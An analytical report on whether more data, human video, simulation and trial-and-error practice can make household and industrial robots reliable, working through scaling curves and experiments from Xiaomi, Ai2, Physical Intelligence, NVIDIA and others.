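The Toyota Research Institute tested whether training a model on many tasks makes the next one easier to learn. Barreiros and colleagues (2026) compared the institute's pretrained models, which it calls large behavior models, with models trained on a single task. They tested both in simulation and on real robots, and the people judging the trials didn't know which model they were watching. Such blind trials are rare in robotics and make the results more credible than most.

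The pretrained models needed only a third to a fifth of the usual task data. Their advantage was larger when test conditions differed from those in training, which is where robots need the most help. Without fine-tuning on the new task, though, the results were mixed, so pretraining reduced the need for task-specific training but did not eliminate it.

Under the scaling formula, if a model behaves as though it had three to five times as much task data, and the exponent is 0.3 with no floor, its failure rate falls by 28% to 38%. A robot that used to fail 40% of the time would fail 25% to 29% of the time. This gain is useful, but it wouldn't by itself make an unreliable robot dependable.

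Generalist ran a much larger study with GEN-0. It pretrained models on different shares of its 270,000 hours of recordings, trained them further on particular tasks, and measured how accurately they predicted the recorded movements. According to *Physical AI*, the prediction error fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data. Models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with seven billion or more kept improving.

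If Generalist is right, robot data behaves much like text, and the benefit of collecting more data may not show up in a model that is too small. But the evidence comes from a company blog post that no outside scientist has reviewed. Generalist used its own tasks and reported errors in predicting movements, not how often robots finished a job.

GEN-1, the successor to GEN-0 that Generalist announced in April 2026, adds little evidence that more data keeps making robots better. The company's hours of recordings had slightly less than doubled by then, which would reduce the error by only about 17% with an exponent of 0.3. So if GEN-1 is far better than GEN-0, most of the improvement probably came from something other than the extra recordings.

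The broadest evidence is Sartor and Thompson's 2025 analysis of 327 papers. They found that robots' performance generally improves as a power law in data, model size and computing power, and does so faster than performance on language tasks. This gives some support to the view that robots mainly need more data. But the average combines very different tasks and measures, and researchers are probably less likely to publish experiments where more data made no difference.

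### Xiaomi's controlled experiment

Xiaomi's July 2026 experiment is the most useful public test because it kept the training method fixed and measured success on real robots. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports that the company's 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings came from more than 1,700 settings. The company cut the recordings into clips of equal length, and a separate AI model described how the gripper and the objects changed during each clip, labelling the whole collection in about two weeks. The robot model learned to produce the movements that would cause the described change.

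Computing costs limited the scaling experiment to about 20,000 of those hours. Xiaomi pretrained a five-billion-parameter model on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of them, and prepared a version without pretraining. It also pretrained a smaller and a larger model on all 20,000 hours. Xiaomi then gave every version the same further training on a varied sample of robot recordings, so that each could control a real robot and follow ordinary instructions.

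The robots had four jobs: putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The training data included all four, but not the rooms or the particular objects. The table gives the average success rates. The rate for 10,000 hours is the final rate minus the six points that the last doubling added.

| Handheld-gripper recordings | Model size (parameters) | Success in new rooms |
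|---|---|---|
| None | 5 billion | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 5 billion | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 5 billion | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 5 billion | 75% |
| 20,000 hours | 2 billion | 61% |
| 20,000 hours | 10 billion | 79% |

The Decoder correctly reported that success rose from about 25% to 75% as the training data increased, but the low figure is for the model with no pretraining on movements. The first 2,500 hours of this pretraining raised success by 27 percentage points, and the next 17,500 hours added 22. The improvement was largest for shoes, where success rose from 0% without this pretraining to 75% with 20,000 hours.

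The failure rate fell from 47% to 31% and then to 25%, which almost exactly matches the scaling formula with an exponent of 0.3 and no floor. On that curve, each doubling of the data removes about a fifth of the remaining failures, so the gains in percentage points shrink even without a plateau. The exponent is also close to the 0.35 that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted for text.

This is good evidence that a lack of data was holding these robots back, at least below 20,000 hours. It is weaker evidence that quantity itself made the difference, because a larger share of the collection presumably covers more rooms and objects too, and Xiaomi didn't vary quantity and variety separately. Judging by Lin and colleagues' results, much of the benefit may have come from variety.

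The number of trials may also have been small. The three model sizes put away shoes 58%, 75% and 92% of the time, which matches 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts. If the other jobs had a similar number of attempts, each average in the table comes from around 50 attempts and could easily be six points too high or too low. The rise from 26% to 75% is far too large to be luck, but the difference between 75% and 79% could well be.

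### Does data matter more than size?

Xiaomi concludes that data is the main bottleneck because larger datasets reduced the error in predicting movements more than larger models did. It says this may be because a model with a few billion parameters is already big enough to learn what 20,000 hours of recordings contain. Models trained on the smaller datasets also overfitted, meaning they started to memorise their examples. The error on new recordings fell and then rose during training with 2,500 and 5,000 hours of data, but kept falling with 10,000 and 20,000 hours.

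The trials on real robots support this ranking less clearly. Doubling the model size twice, from the smallest model to the largest, raised success by 18 points, or 9 per doubling. Doubling the data three times, from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, raised success by 22 points, or about 7 per doubling. So The Decoder's headline, that more data beats bigger models, is right about prediction error but doubtful about the robots' success at putting shoes away.

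Doubling the model's size added 14 points the first time and 4 the second. The last doubling of data added 6. Beyond five billion parameters, more data may have helped more than a larger model, but the 2-point difference is well within the likely margin of error.

The best model size probably also depends on how much data there is. GEN-0's smallest models stopped improving as the data grew, though Generalist had many times more recordings than Xiaomi used in its experiment. Self-driving cars also record data as they drive. Using 500,000 hours of driving, Baniodeh and colleagues (2025) found that developers with more computing power should increase the size of the model 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. Data may matter most for household robots simply because developers still have so little of it.

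### A comparison with π0.5

Xiaomi also tested how quickly its model could learn four new jobs: packing a phone, loading a washing machine, putting paper in a printer and packing a box. None of these jobs appeared in the company's own robot recordings. With an average of nine hours of new recordings per job, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. With partial credit, the scores were 90% and 66%.

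Each model attempted each job ten times, so the totals were 30 successes in 40 attempts against 16 in 40. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance. The results for single jobs are less certain. For example, Xiaomi's model refilled the printer in 7 of 10 attempts, while the better of its two competitors did so in 2. All the models packed the box every time once they had four times as many recordings.

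The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from data. The two models have different designs, and Xiaomi fine-tuned its own model with its own procedure and π0.5 with Physical Intelligence's public one. Xiaomi's model, unlike π0.5, had also been trained on more than 7,200 hours of recordings made with the company's own robots, which probably resembled the robots in the test.

RoboCasa365 is a simulated test of kitchen tasks, some of which combine familiar steps in ways that were not in the training data. On single steps, Xiaomi's model succeeded 80.2% of the time, barely ahead of the previous best of 79.4%. On the new combinations it succeeded 32.1% of the time, more than double the previous best of 14.9%. If pretraining on varied recordings is the reason, it mainly helps the robot apply what it has learned to new combinations of steps, as supporters of the data view would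 expect. Even so, the robot failed about two-thirds of these combinations, and the same model averaged only 13.9% on the 42 tasks of RoboDojo.

### Prediction error and finished work

Generalist's curve would be much more persuasive if lower prediction error reliably meant more completed tasks. Xiaomi's results are encouraging because the models trained on more data predicted movements better and also succeeded more often. In Baniodeh and colleagues' driving experiments, the cars' performance also improved as the error fell.

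The amounts don't match as well, though. Making Xiaomi's model larger improved its predictions less than adding data did, but raised success by at least as much per doubling. One reason may be that prediction error is averaged over every moment of a recording. Most moments are easy, such as moving an arm through empty space, but a job often depends on a few hard ones, such as when the fingers close on a shoe. A model could improve its average without improving at those moments.

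### How repeated recordings lose value

*Mind to Hand* (2025), from the robot maker Astribot, measured how repetition wears out robot data. It used a formula that Muennighoff and colleagues had developed for text, which replaces the amount of data in the scaling formula with an effective amount:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

Here U is the amount of distinct data, R is how many times the model trains on it again after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly the repeats lose value. Suppose that R* is 5 and a company has 1,000 hours of recordings. Training on them once and then repeating them five times is worth about as much as training once on 4,200 hours of distinct recordings. However many times the company repeats them, the total never exceeds the equivalent of 6,000 hours.

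Astribot trained its Lumo-1 model repeatedly on the same recordings of robots picking up and placing objects. A formula closely predicted the model's error on new recordings. When Astribot altered the lighting and viewpoint in the test images, a model trained on the original images did badly. A model trained on altered copies did better, including on scenes and objects unlike any in its training data. Easily added artificial variety can therefore make up for some of what a dataset lacks, though the experiment measured only prediction error.

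The formula covers exact repeats, whereas robot datasets mostly contain near-repeats. *Mind to Hand* describes a way to remove some of them. The method divides the space around the robot into a grid and discards a recording if the arm passes through nearly the same cells as in another recording of the same step.

Near-repeats also make scaling curves harder to interpret. If a company doubles its hours of data by recording more in the same buildings and sees little improvement, it might conclude that more data no longer helps, even though the added recordings contained little that was new.

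### How far the curves can be extended

A power law fitted over a narrow range of data is unreliable far outside it. An exponent of 0.3 fits Xiaomi's three failure rates best, but each rate comes from perhaps 50 attempts, so other curves are plausible. The table shows three curves that pass within four points of all the measurements. I have extended each one to a thousand times the size of the largest dataset in the experiment.

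| Handheld-gripper recordings | Measured failure | Exponent 0.2, no floor | Exponent 0.4, no floor | Exponent 0.45, floor of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 hours | 47% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| 10,000 hours | 31% | 33% | 29% | 31% |
| 20,000 hours | 25% | 29% | 22% | 25% |
| 200,000 hours | | 18% | 9% | 15% |
| 2 million hours | | 11% | 3% | 12% |
| 20 million hours | | 7% | 1% | 11% |

The curves are hard to tell apart over the measured range, but their predictions beyond it are very different. Bringing failures down to 1% would take about 45 million hours of data with an exponent of 0.4, and about 390 billion with an exponent of 0.2. With a floor of 10%, no amount of data would be enough. The best-fitting exponent, 0.3, gives about 910 million hours, which is almost exactly Goldberg's 100,000 years, but the match is a coincidence, and the other answers vary too widely to read anything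 into it.

Wu and colleagues, unusually, publish the uncertainty in their exponents. For the rubbish task, the 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.99. If a power law held from 16 kinds of object to 16,000, the shortfall would shrink 39-fold at the low end of that interval and about 930-fold at the high end.

A curve also applies only to the method and kind of task it was measured on. Allshire and colleagues' three VLAs had success rates from zero to 33% with the same 7,000 hours of data, so a curve for the worst design would have suggested that more data doesn't help. In *The Curse of Precision*, tighter tolerances lowered the exponent, so a curve for putting away shoes may be far too optimistic for inserting plugs.

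*Physical AI* recommends experiments that vary the quantity and variety of data separately and use small training runs to predict the result of a larger one held in reserve. Xiaomi already has the recordings for such a test. If it pretrained the five-billion-parameter model on all 100,000 hours and changed nothing else, the three curves in the table would predict success rates of 79%, 88% and 83% on the four household jobs. It would take a few hundred attempts to tell the highest prediction from the lowest, and many more to tell either from the middle one.

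## Whether human recordings and simulation can replace robot data

If robots need hundreds of millions of hours of varied experience, they won't collect it soon on their own. People do chores all day, and computers can simulate chores around the clock, so the data gap could close quickly if human recordings or simulation could replace robot data. But every substitute leaves something out, and a developer still has to turn what it captures into movements that a particular robot can make.

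### Egocentric video

Egocentric video comes from a camera worn by a person doing a task. It is cheap to record and shows roughly what a robot's head camera would see. But it doesn't contain motor commands or show how hard the person pressed, and it shows human hands rather than the robot's.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, an NVIDIA-led project, turned 20,854 hours of such video into training data for a robot whose hands each have 22 controllable joints. Software first estimated how the camera had moved through the room and where 21 points on each hand were. It then calculated how the wrist had moved since the start of a short clip:

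movement by time t = (wrist pose at the start)⁻¹ × (wrist pose at time t)

A pose is a position plus an orientation. Multiplying by the inverse of the starting pose is much like subtracting a starting point, so a nod of the wearer's head doesn't count as arm movement. Finally, a program found the joint angles that brought the robot's fingers closest to the person's, so the model could learn from the video as though a robot had recorded it.

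When the researchers left out the finger angles and pretrained a model on wrist movements alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of video, then fine-tuned each on teleoperated robot demonstrations of five fiddly tasks, such as unscrewing bottle caps, picking up fruit with tongs and moving liquid with a syringe. Most tasks had 100 demonstrations. The average score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, which gives an exponent of about 0.3 in the scaling formula, assuming enough video could reduce the shortfall to zero. Xiaomi's handheld-gripper recordings gave the same exponent.

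The error in predicting people's hand movements followed a remarkably neat curve:

error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper gives D in hours, but the squared error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000.

Zheng and colleagues see no evidence of diminishing returns. In one sense a logarithm always has them, because going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours reduces the error only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 did. The line must also flatten before about 3 million hours, where these rounded constants would put the error at zero.

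*Motus2* (2026) found a similar trend with video from stereo cameras, again between 2,000 and 20,000 hours. That experiment measured only how well the model predicted people's movements, so it doesn't add to the evidence about robots.

A small set of matched recordings made the video go further. People and a teleoperated robot did similar tasks at similar tables, with their cameras in the same positions, for about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. After training on both the large video collection and this matched set, the model needed only one robot demonstration of a new task, along with 100 human ones per object. It scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles. Models that had skipped either stage of training failed. (The paper calls these figures success rates, but its appendix describes a score with partial credit.)

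The robot's hand was an unusually good match for a person's. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists as open questions how much of the gain depends on this match and whether the method would work as well with hands that look nothing like human ones. Zheng and colleagues' tests on a Unitree humanoid with three-fingered hands partly answer this. Its success rate rose by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks they tried, but they had included some recordings from that robot in the training.

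### When human video starts to help

Physical Intelligence instead started with a model already trained on a lot of robot data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) collected just 14 hours of human recordings and fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mix of these and robot recordings of the most similar tasks. They treated the person as another kind of robot and each hand as a gripper, calculating its position from points on the palm and two fingers. They couldn't reliably tell from the video how far the hand was open, so the model had to learn from robot data alone when to open and close its gripper.

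In each test, the human recordings contained something the robot recordings lacked. For example, robots had packed eggs into cartons, but only people had sorted them by colour.

| Task | What only the human recordings showed | Robot data only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The home used for the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The home used for the test | 25% | 50% |
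| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

No separate planner chose the steps in the table and egg tasks, so the human recordings must have changed how the robot moved, as well as teaching it what to do with the eggs.

Kareer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with models that had seen less varied robot data. Human recordings did not help a model with no robot pretraining, or one pretrained on a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks. The recordings helped a great deal when the model had seen three-quarters or more of that variety, and even more when the pretraining included data from other kinds of robot.

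On this evidence, human video makes robot data more useful but can't replace it at the start. That seems to conflict with *EgoScale*, in which Zheng and colleagues found that human video helped models that had no broad robot pretraining. The results possibly differ because Zheng and colleagues used over a thousand times as much video, recorded the fingers in detail, and had a robot hand that could copy them. A few hours of human video may be enough for a model already trained on broad robot data, while one without that training may need thousands. Nobody has tested this by varying both kinds of data in one experiment.

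### Handheld grippers

A handheld gripper avoids much of the translation. The two-fingered UMI device tracks its own movement, and a robot arm can hold the same kind of gripper with the camera in the same place, so the two camera views are similar. The device can also record how far its fingers are open, which Kareer and colleagues couldn't get from video. The developer mainly has to find joint angles that put the robot's gripper where the person held the device.

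The robot's arm behind the gripper still differs from a person's. A person may move faster than the robot can follow, or reach round an obstacle in a way its joints don't allow. Domae and colleagues say the main remaining work is to reproduce the recorded motion while keeping contact stable, since a stiff robot arm may push harder than the person's wrist did.

Handheld devices also make it hard for people to work naturally, according to Kareer and colleagues, who therefore chose cameras. For a robot with jointed fingers, ordinary video of hands may be the closer match, because a two-fingered gripper can't show what the other fingers would do. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, describes the choice between sources as a trade-off between scale, fidelity and the physical signals each can capture. It is working on handheld grippers, teleoperation and simulation at once.

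Xiaomi's experiment is the best sign that the approach works at scale, though every model in it also trained on some robot recordings.

### Generated video

A video generator can produce clips of actions that nobody performed. The developer first adapts the generator to footage of the robot, then gives it a picture of a scene and an instruction such as "pour the water". The generator then produces a clip of the robot appearing to do the task. Another model estimates which movements would lead from each frame to the next, and the clip and the estimated movements together become a training example.

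NVIDIA tried this on real robots in its 2025 DreamGen project. A humanoid learned 22 new behaviours with very little robot data. Its teleoperated recordings covered only picking up and placing objects in one room. It still failed at the new behaviours more often than it succeeded, and the generator needed the robot recordings to learn what the robot looked like and how it moved.

Generated clips can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. A cup might start to move just before the gripper reaches it, and the model would learn from an impossible grasp. DreamZero soon replaces its predicted frames with real camera images, but a false clip stays in a training set unless somebody filters it out.

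### Why simulation suits walking better than handling objects

Like generated video, simulation doesn't need a person to act out each example. It also records the position of every object and every command to the motors, so the data needs no translation. But its physics is inaccurate, which matters much more for some tasks than for others.

A walking robot mostly touches one thing, the ground, and can correct a poor step with the next one. Developers also don't need to know exactly what the ground will be like, because they can use randomisation, varying the simulated terrain, friction and weights so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. According to Understanding AI, Skild AI trained a model in simulation for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the model could then control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn the robot's legs in half.

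Handling objects depends on small forces at changing points of contact. To hold a mug by its sides, each of two fingers has to press with a force of at least

force = weight / (2 × friction)

where friction is a number that depends on the two surfaces. A 300-gram mug weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the simulator sets friction at 0.6, a robot can learn to press with 2.5 newtons. If the real value is 0.4, it needs 3.7, and the mug slips. Randomisation can solve this. A robot that practises with friction as low as 0.3 will learn to press with at least 4.9 newtons, which is fine for a mug. It may be too much for a ripe strawberry, though, and then the robot has to sense what it is holding instead of relying on one safe habit.

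Cloth is harder still to simulate. Six numbers describe a mug's position and orientation, but a shirt simulated as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500, and its layers stretch, fold and rub against one another. Randomising a poor model of cloth produces many different inaccurate shirts, and a real shirt may not resemble any of them.

### Ai2's simulated training set

Ai2's *MolmoB0T* (2026) makes the strongest recent case for simulation. It describes robots that worked in the real world after training on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no real robot data. Understanding AI reports that the demonstrations totalled 5,704 hours across 94,200 environments.

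Scripted programs produced the demonstrations by trying possible grasps, checking that the arm could reach them, and carrying out each stage of the task. The researchers varied the lighting, textures, friction, weights and camera positions, and added small errors to the movements so that the data also included recoveries from mistakes.

They then tested the models on a real robot arm in four settings at two institutions. Each model had 120 attempts at picking up and placing objects. Their best model succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real recordings.

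The researchers attribute this gap to data, but much of it must come from the model. They also trained a copy of π0, Physical Intelligence's older design, on the same simulated demonstrations, and it succeeded only 46.5% of the time. So 33 of the 40 points are a difference between two models trained on the same data. Comparing that copy with the original π0 is a fairer test of the data, and the copy did significantly better. For picking up and placing rigid objects, simulated data beat a larger amount of real data. But Physical Intelligence collected its recordings to teach many other skills as well, including some that Ai2 didn't attempt.

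Results were worse for jointed objects. A model trained only to open doors succeeded 77.7% of the time in simulation. In nine attempts on three real doors, it grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice. Hardware faults interfered with the real-world trials, so the drop in success overstates the gap between simulation and reality by an unknown amount.

The researchers restricted the study to objects that simulators handle accurately. They leave open whether the method can extend to inserting parts or to handling cloth, rope, food or liquids. They also say that dependable use may require recordings from the place where the robot will work, including recordings of its own failures. They hope simulation will supply the easy interactions in bulk, so that people can record the tasks that are hard to simulate or script.

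### Levine's objection and the bet on variety

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, made the best-known argument against relying on substitutes for robot data in his 2025 essay "Sporks of AGI". The title compares them to a spork, which does the job of both a spoon and a fork, but neither very well. Levine argues that every substitute depends on someone's guess about what a robot has in common with its stand-in, such as a simulated arm, a human hand or a handheld gripper, and that the differences between the two limit the robot to learning only what works for both.

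He expects the problem to get worse as models improve, because a better model can more easily tell the two settings apart and will learn a separate behaviour for each. Developers can hide the differences, for instance by removing a camera view that reveals them, but this also removes information the robot could have used. He accepts substitutes as a supplement to real robot data.

Pilots learn a lot in simulators, but Levine told the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that they know the aim is to fly a real aircraft and pay attention accordingly. He said a model trained on several kinds of data lacks that guide to which data matters, and compared it to someone who sets out to master a flying game and later ends up in a real cockpit. In May 2026 he was still making the case for real-world data, on Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*.

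Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the Ai2 project, and Deepak Pathak of Skild AI think that enough variety in simulation can overcome its differences from the real world. Krishna told Understanding AI that the project was a bet on this idea. Pathak argued that a model that has learned to adapt to enough simulated places and robot bodies will adapt to the real world too. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic about simulation.

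Ai2's own experiments give only mixed support to its bet that variety is what closes the sim-to-real gap. More demonstrations made the robot better at picking things up. More kinds of object helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real robot, and more environments made little difference in either setting. Each real-world result came from just 30 attempts, so the tests could have missed a gain of 10 or 15 percentage points. Picking up an object may also be too simple a task to need much variety. Still, if the bet is right, the benefit of variety should have been clearer.

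The best evidence against Levine's prediction comes from a paper he co-wrote. Kareer and colleagues examined how π0.5 represented human and robot recordings internally. Without robot pretraining, the two formed separate groups. As the pretraining became more varied, the groups overlapped more and the human recordings became more useful. So a better-trained model seemed to treat people and robots as more alike, whereas Levine's argument suggests it should learn to separate them. But the comparison varied the pretraining data, not the size of the model, and overlap in a two-dimensional plot doesn't prove that the model can't distinguish human recordings from robot ones.

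One reader of Levine's essay replied, more practically, that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills and only then play strong opponents. By this analogy, the important question is how much real-world data a robot needs.

### What an hour of a substitute is worth

A few studies allow a rough estimate of how much other data it takes to replace a given amount of robot data, though none was designed to measure this across many tasks. *EgoScale* doesn't allow such an estimate, because it increased the amount of video while keeping the number of robot demonstrations fixed.

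*HumanEgo* (2026) compares human video and teleoperation on one task, serving bread. Its own model succeeded 57.5% of the time after training on eight minutes of human video, while ACT, an established imitation-learning model, succeeded 52.5% of the time after training on 30 minutes of teleoperation. The paper calls this a 3.75-fold saving in collection time, but it compares two different models. When HumanEgo's model was trained on 30 minutes of each kind of data, it reached 65% with teleoperation and 95% with human video. If its success rate rose linearly between 8 and 30 minutes of video, it would have passed 65% after about 12 minutes, a saving of roughly 2.4-fold.

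| Study | Substitute | Robot data that one hour replaced | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HumanEgo* | Human video | About 2.4 hours | Serving bread |
| Kareer and colleagues | Human video | About 1 hour | Sorting eggs, tidying a dresser |
| Kareer and colleagues | Human video | Well under 1 hour | Clearing a table |
| *MolmoB0T* | Simulation | At least 1.75 hours | Picking up and placing objects |

An hour of human video can be more useful than an hour of teleoperation because people work faster, more smoothly and with fewer pauses. But how the two compare clearly depends on the task. On the table-clearing task, human recordings alone gave a score of 25%, compared with 65% for recordings from the robot itself. Recordings from a different robot also helped, but less than the robot's own. The simulation figure is the least certain, because it comes from comparing Ai2's data with recordings that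 covered much more than picking and placing.

All these exchange rates also come from robots that still fail fairly often, and nobody has measured one for a robot that succeeds 99% of the time. If Levine is right, a substitute will be worth less as a robot approaches that level, because the last failures will involve the details that the substitute gets wrong.

Even if an hour of human video were worth no more than an hour of teleoperation, the supply of data could be much larger, because people can record video while doing jobs they already have. A million workers wearing cameras for 2,000 hours a year would record Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in about five months.

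Those recordings would still have to be prepared for training. Huxiu's *具身智能的数据困境，不只在数量* (2026) quotes an unnamed industry source who says that this sometimes costs three to five times as much as collecting the data. Teleoperation has a similar problem. Potter understands that only a fraction of teleoperation recordings end up being useful. To compare costs, one would therefore have to count the usable hours from each source, but the published exchange rates are based only on the time spent recording.

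## Whether trial-and-error learning can make robots reliable

Language models that had only learned to imitate text often gave fluent wrong answers, and they became much more reliable at mathematics and programming once developers added reinforcement learning. Most robots that handle objects still rely mainly on imitation. If reinforcement learning can help robots as much as it helped language models, robotics may need a way to make it affordable more than it needs a new idea.

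### Why copying breaks down over long tasks

A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes finishes a 20-step chore only about 36% of the time. To finish 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right with probability

0.99^(1/20) = 0.9995

or 99.95%, which allows one failure in 2,000 steps.

This is much less demanding if the robot can recover from failures. If it notices each failed step and gets one more try, with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and it finishes the chore about 95% of the time.

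Copying teaches a robot little about recovery, though, because skilled demonstrators rarely make the mistakes that a model makes. Suppose a robot grips a cup slightly too high and the cup tilts. If the demonstrators always held the cup level, the model has no example of what to do with a tilted one. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong and to lead to a situation even less like the recordings, a problem roboticists call compounding error.

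Failing to recover from mistakes hurts robots most on long tasks. Suppose a robot makes T movements, with a chance ε of a mistake on each one as long as the situation is familiar. If it always recovers at once, it makes about εT mistakes in total. If it never recovers and gets every later movement wrong, it makes about εT²/2. With 1,000 movements and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, that is 0.1 mistakes against about 50. Real robots fall somewhere in between, but because the second total grows with the square of the number of movements, a model can copy each movement almost perfectly and still fail at long chores.

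Tests on recorded data miss this problem, because the model never has to live with the results of its own movements. When Hochedel and Lalonde (2026) fine-tuned two VLAs for an industrial arm, the models looked promising on such tests but behaved unstably when they controlled the arm. (Hochedel and Lalonde put this down to the whole chain from data to controls, so compounding error may be only part of it.)

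Testing one attempt at a time can also overstate a robot's reliability. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes early experiments in which models with a high success rate on single attempts got worse rapidly when they had to repeat a job. Their training recordings had ended at each success, so the developers added recordings of the robot repeating the same job without a break.

### Correction by people

One remedy is to collect examples of the situations the robot's own mistakes lead to. In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), a method from 2011, a model trained on demonstrations controls the robot while an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches. Developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the model and repeat. In a more practical version, human-gated DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it is going wrong, and the correction becomes training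 data.

This needs an expert on hand whenever the robot practises, and letting a half-trained model act can be dangerous. Stanford's *Imitation Learning* also warns that a few corrections among thousands of old demonstrations may have little effect, while too many can make the robot good at recovering but worse at the ordinary task.

Corrections also do little to make a robot faster. A person who takes over in the middle of a movement interrupts it, and even experts don't take over consistently. Corrections can show a robot how to pick up a shirt it has dropped, but probably not how to fold it two seconds faster.

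### Why practice is expensive for a robot

A language model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times in parallel, and a program can check each answer and restore the starting conditions within seconds. A robot practising with an espresso machine has to wait for the coffee to brew, and then someone has to clean up, put everything back and decide whether the attempt succeeded.

Robots also wear out. *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), an essay by a robotics researcher at Google, says that four-legged robots and five-fingered hands could run only a few hundred trials before a part began to wear down or break.

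A robot that starts with no skill may never get a reward to learn from. If random movements drove in a nail once in a million attempts, a robot making one attempt a minute would take about two years to succeed once. A robot that already succeeded 30% of the time would get a reward every three or four minutes.

Researchers ran into this problem in 2017 when they tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. Understanding AI reports that the robot failed to learn when rewarded only for completing the task. The researchers then used shaped rewards, which give points for progress such as touching the hammer or picking it up. The robot learned after about 50 hours of training, but its technique was still awkward. When it started from 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and hammered better.

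Learning from scratch can work for a simple skill that a robot often gets right by luck. QT-Opt, a Google system for picking things up, learned from over 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). That many attempts at making espresso would be impractical. Developers therefore now start with a VLA that has already learned from demonstrations, as the hammering experiment suggested, but on a larger scale.

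### Practice on real robots

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) took a Physical Intelligence vision-language-action model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and had it practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes took over to correct the robot.

A single verdict on an attempt lasting several minutes doesn't show which movements were good. The researchers therefore trained a second model to look at the scene and predict how many steps remained until success. They could then score each stretch of movement by its advantage, which for a successful attempt is

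advantage = steps expected before − steps taken − steps expected after

If the second model predicts 300 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 230, the robot has gained 20 steps, which is its advantage. If the robot fumbles the coffee and the estimate rises to 400 instead, the advantage is −150. The researchers labelled every movement as having a high or low advantage and trained the VLA on both kinds. When they ran the robot, they gave the VLA the "high" label so that it imitated the better movements. Physical Intelligence later used quality labels in much the same way in π0.7.

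On the two hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Copying slow operators could hardly have made the robot so much faster. The success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The company also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours straight.

Practice also worked without human corrections. Amin and colleagues laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The choice of algorithm mattered, because two established reinforcement-learning methods did far worse than theirs with the same data on another laundry task.

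Researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, taught a robot to thread a shoelace, a task that needs millimetre precision (Li, Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *GR-RL*). A VLA trained to copy all their teleoperated recordings succeeded 45.7% of the time. The operators had often hesitated or missed the eyelet, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a critic, a model that here estimated how close the robot was to finishing. They discarded recorded movements that made the estimate drop, which raised success to 61.6%. Adding mirror-image copies of the recordings raised it to 72.7%, and practice on the real robot raised it to 83.3%.

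Less than a third of the improvement therefore came from practice, though the critic that cleaned up the recordings was also trained by reinforcement learning. Practice was also hard to set up because shifting the wrist at random almost never gets a lace through an eyelet. The VLA turns a set of random numbers into each movement, so the researchers trained a small network to choose those numbers. This kept every attempt close to movements the VLA had already learned.

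The 83.3% is rather uncertain, because the paper doesn't give the number of test attempts. The average over recent attempts had passed 90% during training. Li and colleagues also admit that the robot's behaviour could be unstable while it practised.

AGIBOT, a Chinese robot maker, has the strongest result of 2026. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on eight tasks at once, using 16 two-armed robots. Four tasks involved restocking a shop. The other four were brewing tea, mixing a cocktail, making fruit juice and packing shoes, which took three to five minutes each. The robots practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, while a central computer kept updating the model and sending it back to them.

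The final model averaged 0.95 across the eight tasks. On the long tasks it scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for imitation alone and 0.79 for a model trained by reinforcement learning on old recordings, without practice. Human-gated DAgger scored 0.73 with the same four hours, and the developers' own version of the π∗0.6 method scored 0.77. This is good evidence that robots can learn more from their own successes and failures than from corrections alone.

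Judges gave each step of a long task a full point, half a point for a minor flaw or one retry, or nothing, so a score of 0.91 doesn't show how often the robot finished the whole task. The robot would have finished every time if it lost points only for minor flaws and single retries, but only 57% of the time if it lost them all to failed steps, spread evenly over a six-step task.

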